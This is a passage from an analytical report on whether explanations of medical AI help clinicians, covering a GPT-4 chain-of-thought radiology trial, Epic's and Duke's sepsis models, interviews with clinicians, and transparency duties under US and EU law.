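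The good explanations raise a different concern, because He and colleagues produced them by starting with a method related to Shapley values that also credits pairs of inputs, and then penalising explanations that contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down and his blood glucose after lunch had gone up. The original explanation treated this as a reason for a lower dose, which is medically wrong, and the revised one treated it as a reason for a higher dose. Specialists judged 52.5% of the original items fully correct and 74.3% of the revised ones.

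This made the explanations more plausible but did not change the network. If the network did lower the dose for that reason, the revision hid a dangerous fault. Someone could likewise require every explanation of the pneumonia network's predictions to show asthma raising the risk, and doctors would then never learn that the network lowered its risk estimate for patients with asthma.

### Chain-of-thought advice for radiologists

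Written rationales have produced one of the most encouraging results with doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

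The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group had no AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
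|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The chain-of-thought group also did 7.2 points better than the group that saw only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

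The comparison is flawed because the groups received different diagnoses as well as different explanations. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The extra case represents five percentage points, so it could account for most of the 7.2-point difference if the radiologists could not have solved it without help.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways and got conflicting results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain-of-thought group still did better, with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer. But when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the chain of thought had no significant effect. They point out that this removes the cases where the advice made the largest difference, but those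 are also the worst cases for isolating the effect of the reasoning, because the groups received advice of different quality. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and background also weakened the advantage over a plain diagnosis, to a level that is not significant at the usual 5% threshold.

The rates at which radiologists followed GPT-4 also do not support the proposed mechanism. The ranges below depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

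| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses (first on the list) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who read a chain of thought followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The main difference was that they accepted correct advice more often. They were no less likely to accept a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it was faulty, which suggests they weren't checking the reasoning closely. The list of five diagnoses did lead to many more errors, perhaps because it discouraged radiologists from thinking of a sixth.

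A hospital that only wants to know which prompt to use may not care why chain-of-thought advice did better, but it would care that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, as Spitzer and colleagues note. The trial does not show that reading a model's reasoning protects doctors from its mistakes. Researchers could test that by giving two groups the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, and showing the reasoning to only one group. Even a clear benefit would not mean the reasoning was faithful, as the tests of written rationales showed.

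### The wider record

Ud Din and colleagues' review covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk. The table shows the results of studies that explicitly measured an outcome.

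| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for decisions overstate the benefit of explanations. They include the study of neurosurgeons, in which nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's prediction, and some of the other studies may have the same problem. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review that is not limited to images, made the more useful comparison between AI with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five of its 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

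The eight most reliable studies are even less favourable to explanations. As Ud Din and colleagues describe them, none found that explanations made doctors' diagnoses more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. In one, 28 clinicians assessed possible breast cancers with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the system harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, much as seeing eight weights had confused people pricing apartments. In another, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an AI's output better than they did. Several of the others mainly measured how useful or satisfying people found the explanations.

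Ud Din and colleagues think similar cases, counterfactual images and named medical concepts are more promising than heat maps. This is plausible because these explanations give a doctor something to compare or check, but the evidence is limited. The largest study in their favour compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map among 118 non-experts, who rated their trust and satisfaction. Two studies that reported better diagnoses had 10 and 16 clinicians. In one, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. The trial of similar X-rays described earlier was larger and did not show a benefit.

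### What vignettes cannot show about practice

Most of these experiments used vignettes or stored images, so researchers could show every participant the same patients and know the right answers. The researchers also chose how often the AI was wrong, so the overall accuracy in a trial is not an estimate of accuracy in a hospital. Separate results for right and wrong advice carry over better, but they still depend on how difficult the chosen cases are.

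A hospital doctor can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might reveal an error that would go unnoticed in a vignette. But the doctor may also be tired or interrupted and have no time to read 190 words of reasoning, the average length of GPT-4's chains of thought in the radiology trial. So vignettes could exaggerate either the harm of bad advice or the benefit of good explanations.

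Some studies test explanations in conditions closer to ordinary clinical work. In one that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 45 physicians in an emergency department saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A study at three other centres found a significant improvement, so the emergency department result may not hold elsewhere.

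Kraft and colleagues gave eight sleep specialists their usual task of marking brief awakenings in overnight recordings, with about twelve hours of data each. The specialists worked alone, with a network's suggestions, or with suggestions accompanied by confidence scores and feature attributions. Kraft and colleagues call the last version "white box", although the network was just as opaque. When specialists used the AI only to check their finished work, their scores for finding individual awakenings were around 30% better with the explanations than without them. This fits the apartment experiment, in which people did better when they formed their own opinion first. Using the AI only as a final check took longer, though, and most of the specialists preferred to have help from the start. The researchers also measured performance against the clinical standard on which they had trained the network,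 which favours anyone who agrees with the network.

Experiments that last an hour or a day also can't show what clinicians learn from using a model for months. Jabbour's participants saw six vignettes with AI, too few to discover that a model overestimates pneumonia in people over 80. A doctor who used the model every day might notice this after some months, or might have stopped looking at the heat maps by then. None of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review followed clinicians long enough to find out, and the reviewers found no measurements of patient outcomes.

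## Deployed systems, clinicians' accounts and legal duties

The experiments described so far lasted hours or days, but some hospitals have used prediction models for years. Many of these models warn of sepsis, an abnormal response to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. Early treatment saves lives, so the software recalculates each patient's risk every few minutes or hours and alerts staff when the risk is high. Two of these systems are useful to compare because one was a logistic regression and the other a deep network.

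### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a penalised logistic regression. The pneumonia team had chosen the same basic type of model because people could read its weights.

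The Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly when researchers outside Epic tested it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms. Epic disputed the study. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the dispute to the definition of sepsis, because Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

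In external tests, the model's AUROC also varied widely between hospitals, from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

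A logistic regression is decomposable only for people who can see its weights, and this one was proprietary. Without the weights, a doctor can't check how the model works any better than if it were a deep network. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Epic's customers can get full details of how the company developed the second version, so a hospital may learn more than an independent researcher.

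Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert after the order gives them little new information. A doctor who saw a large weight for antibiotics might have spotted this problem, much as Caruana and colleagues spotted the asthma term. But nobody could have learned from the weights that the model's AUROC in Michigan would be 0.63, because that required testing it on patients there.

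### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022, this time using boosted trees, which are opaque. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare false alarms, they set each model's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
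| Fitted to each hospital's own patients | No | Yes |
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better in every health system, but most of its alerts were still false. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across systems, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

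This comparison does not show that opaque models are better at predicting sepsis, because Epic changed more than the type of model. A logistic regression refitted to each hospital's patients might have improved too. Staff also saw the second version's alerts during the study. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient became more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which would have made the model look more accurate.

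Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version on 198,494 visits without showing staff the scores. Its AUROC was 0.89 with Wong and colleagues' definition, and 0.85 and 0.94 with two other common definitions. When they kept only the predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often a sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off, so it is unclear how much the model depends on doctors' suspicions. They investigated this using the times of the orders and did not need to read the model's trees.

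### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch, around a deep network. Its developers, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, made no deliberate effort to explain the network's output. In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), they argued that doctors already use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work, and that experts disagree about what sepsis is.

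The network uses emergency patients' records to update their risk scores every hour. If a score exceeds 60%, the patient's card turns red on a tablet that a specialist nurse monitors. The nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. If the doctor treats the patient, the nurse checks that each recommended step takes place. Only about 20% of red alerts were correct, so staff could not interpret the score as a probability.

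The team had learned from an earlier alert system at the hospital, which had interrupted staff more than 100 times a day about some patients. Staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. This time the team had nurses screen the alerts, and relied on several other measures to earn trust:

- They developed the network on Duke's own patients, compared it with other methods, and ran the system for three months before launch without using it in patient care.
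- They presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and trained the nurses one to one.
- They registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside safety board, and discussed switching the system off if it did not help.
- They wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a drug label. It gives the network's accuracy, warns against using it in intensive care without further tests, and states that it provides no reasons for high scores.

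Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that the share of sepsis patients who received the full recommended treatment rose from 28% before the launch to 63% in the following months. But the figures compare different periods without a control group, and they measure treatment steps rather than survival. A nurse who telephones doctors and follows up on each step could improve treatment even if the model were mediocre.

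### How staff coped without explanations

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with seven emergency doctors and eight nurses who used Sepsis Watch. The nurses came to trust it as they saw it identify patients who turned out to have sepsis. The doctors were less convinced, and some wanted to know how and why it had made a prediction. They sometimes asked the nurses, who did not know either. Four of the fifteen had helped develop the system, so the interviews may make it look better than it was.

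One doctor said that an hour after he ordered blood cultures for a patient, he would almost always get a call from Sepsis Watch about the patient's high risk. He had inferred this pattern from experience and may have been wrong about the model, but developers could test such a pattern by removing the order from the record and running the network again.

Other guesses were false. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a nurse who believed the system searched medical records for keywords. The team changed its training and documentation after learning of such misunderstandings. These misunderstandings weaken the case for omitting explanations, since staff supplied their own when the system gave none. But correcting the nurse's belief required only a general description of the network, not a reason for each score.

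Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision has to be explainable even though a model's output does not. To explain the decision, the nurses looked in the patient's chart for reasons to suspect sepsis before they called. These were reasons to treat the patient, and nobody presented them as an explanation of the network's output.

Duke's Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can put an opaque model into routine use without explaining its predictions, though transparency might still have helped. The system differed from the first Epic model in its training data, testing, staffing and type of model, and any of these could account for its better reception. The accuracy figures are also hard to compare. Sepsis Watch had an AUROC of 0.94 on later patients at Duke, but Dutta and colleagues found that using a different definition of sepsis, with nothing else altered, changed another model's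 AUROC by 0.09. To isolate the effect of explanations, a hospital would have to keep the same model and workflow and randomly assign some staff to see reasons for the alerts.

### What clinicians ask for

Lipton complained in 2017 that few researchers had asked clinicians what they want to know. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues interviewed doctors from intensive care and emergency departments. The doctors wanted to see which facts about the patient had driven a prediction so that they could compare these with their own judgement. They also saw explanations as a way to justify decisions to colleagues and patients.

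Other clinicians asked about the model as a whole. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes interviews from 2019 in which pathologists wanted to know what data a prostate cancer tool had been trained on, and whether it tended to be cautious or liberal in its diagnoses. A page of documentation could provide this information, which a heat map of one biopsy would not show.

Clinicians in more recent interviews put less emphasis on how models work. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted guidance on how to act on a model's output within their usual work, while the experts stressed technical characteristics and performance figures. For example, a doctor who sees a sepsis risk of 30% may care more about whether that risk justifies starting antibiotics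 than about how the model weighted the patient's temperature.

In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals and interviewed six. The participants wanted explanations, but they ranked clinical validation and bias above explainability as influences on their trust.

This ranking may not show what their trust depends on, because people may rank highest the factors they think ought to matter. Most participants were from Navarra in Spain, and Cadena-Yanez and colleagues recruited them by email, which may have attracted people already interested in AI.

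For *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) held a series of workshops in Geneva instead of using a single questionnaire. The panel included health professionals, patients, students and software developers. At the start, 13 of 29 participants had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important. Survey support for transparency may therefore be a poor guide to what people would do with it.

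The Geneva panel considered human review of automated decisions the most critical requirement (84% of participants) and wanted more transparency for riskier uses, such as recommending treatment. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on opaque models, post-hoc explanations and transparent models hardly changed what they asked for. Their demands may not have depended on technical knowledge, or the briefing may have been too short.

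Patients may not want the same things as doctors. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2026) reports a survey of the public in which accuracy was the most important attribute and having a clinician present made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit that used AI.

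None of these answers shows that explanations improve judgement. Trust is useful only if people trust a model more when it is right than when it is wrong, and a survey about a hypothetical system cannot measure that. One Duke doctor advised colleagues to trust Sepsis Watch because it was probably smarter than clinicians. A survey would have counted this as high trust, but it was a poor reason to follow an alert. Other doctors told Sandhu that they distrusted some alerts but still watched those patients more closely or ordered tests sooner, which is sensible when most alerts are false.

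### American law: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

In the United States, whether a doctor can review a model's reasons helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. In 2016, Congress added an exemption to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (section 520(o)(1)(E)) for some software that uses medical information to support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. To qualify, the software must also let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations for an individual patient.

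Software that analyses medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors, cannot use the exemption. Adding a heat map to a network that detects pneumonia therefore does not make it exempt, however faithful the map is.

For software that uses patient records, a transparent model is the easiest way to meet the test. A point score could show the doctor each finding, its points and the study behind them. But the doctor must be able to see this information, so a logistic regression whose details are kept secret would fail. The law does not require a particular type of model, and the FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, relies heavily on documentation. It recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results, along with the patient information used for the software's recommendation.

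General documentation alone is unlikely to be enough, because the doctor has to review the basis for a recommendation about a particular patient. A list of Shapley values would be a weak substitute, since it would not show why the recommendation is medically sound. The time available for review also matters. The 2022 version of the guidance gave a sepsis alarm as an example of software that remains a device. Someone who has to act at once has little time to review even a five-item score.

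Software that fails the test is still legal, but its maker has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. The agency can authorise an opaque model on evidence that it is safe and effective.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. These include most diagnostic software, because European law requires an outside body to assess it as a medical device. They also include systems that triage emergency patients.

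Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Makers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limitations, as well as any features that help to explain its output.

The Act therefore requires documentation even for a transparent model. A point score supplied without a statement of its accuracy and intended patients would not comply. An opaque model could comply if its instructions let staff interpret the output properly, although the Act does not specify how much transparency is enough. A post-hoc explanation might help staff interpret the output, but it could not replace the instructions. Duke's Model Facts sheet already contains some of the required information.

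Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system. They need to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to disregard or override its output. This is close to the human review that the Geneva panel wanted most. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid, but a heat map that made doctors more likely to accept wrong advice would weaken oversight.

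Article 86 gives the people affected by a decision a separate right to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only the uses listed in one of the Act's annexes, such as emergency triage. It doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which is high-risk because it is a medical device rather than because it appears on that list. Where the right applies, a hospital would have to explain what the software contributed and why staff decided as they did. A transparent model would make this easier, but a heat map or a technical manual would not be enough.

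An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed hospitals' and makers' duties under the Act for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, so the postponement may not cover it.

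### The European court's ruling on automated decisions

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check.

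The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

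A transparent model therefore does not satisfy the ruling by itself, since a patient might not understand a logistic regression even if she were given all its weights. But a transparent model does make a suitable explanation easy to write. With the invented pneumonia score, a hospital could tell the patient how many of her points came from new confusion and what her predicted risk would have been without it.

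A hospital could make a similar counterfactual statement about an opaque model by changing the input and running the model again. This post-hoc explanation would be faithful to the model, but only for the changes tested. A written rationale that did not match the model's computation would not meet the court's requirement, however plausible it was, because the court asked for the principles actually applied. General documentation would also be insufficient if it did not explain how the system had used the individual patient's data.

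The ruling concerned credit, and the right applies mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It probably does not cover decisions by a doctor who considers a model's prediction along with other evidence. It might apply in a hospital where staff nearly always followed a triage score, because the court had ruled in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when others draw strongly on it.

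A company that objects to disclosure on the grounds that its model is a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.
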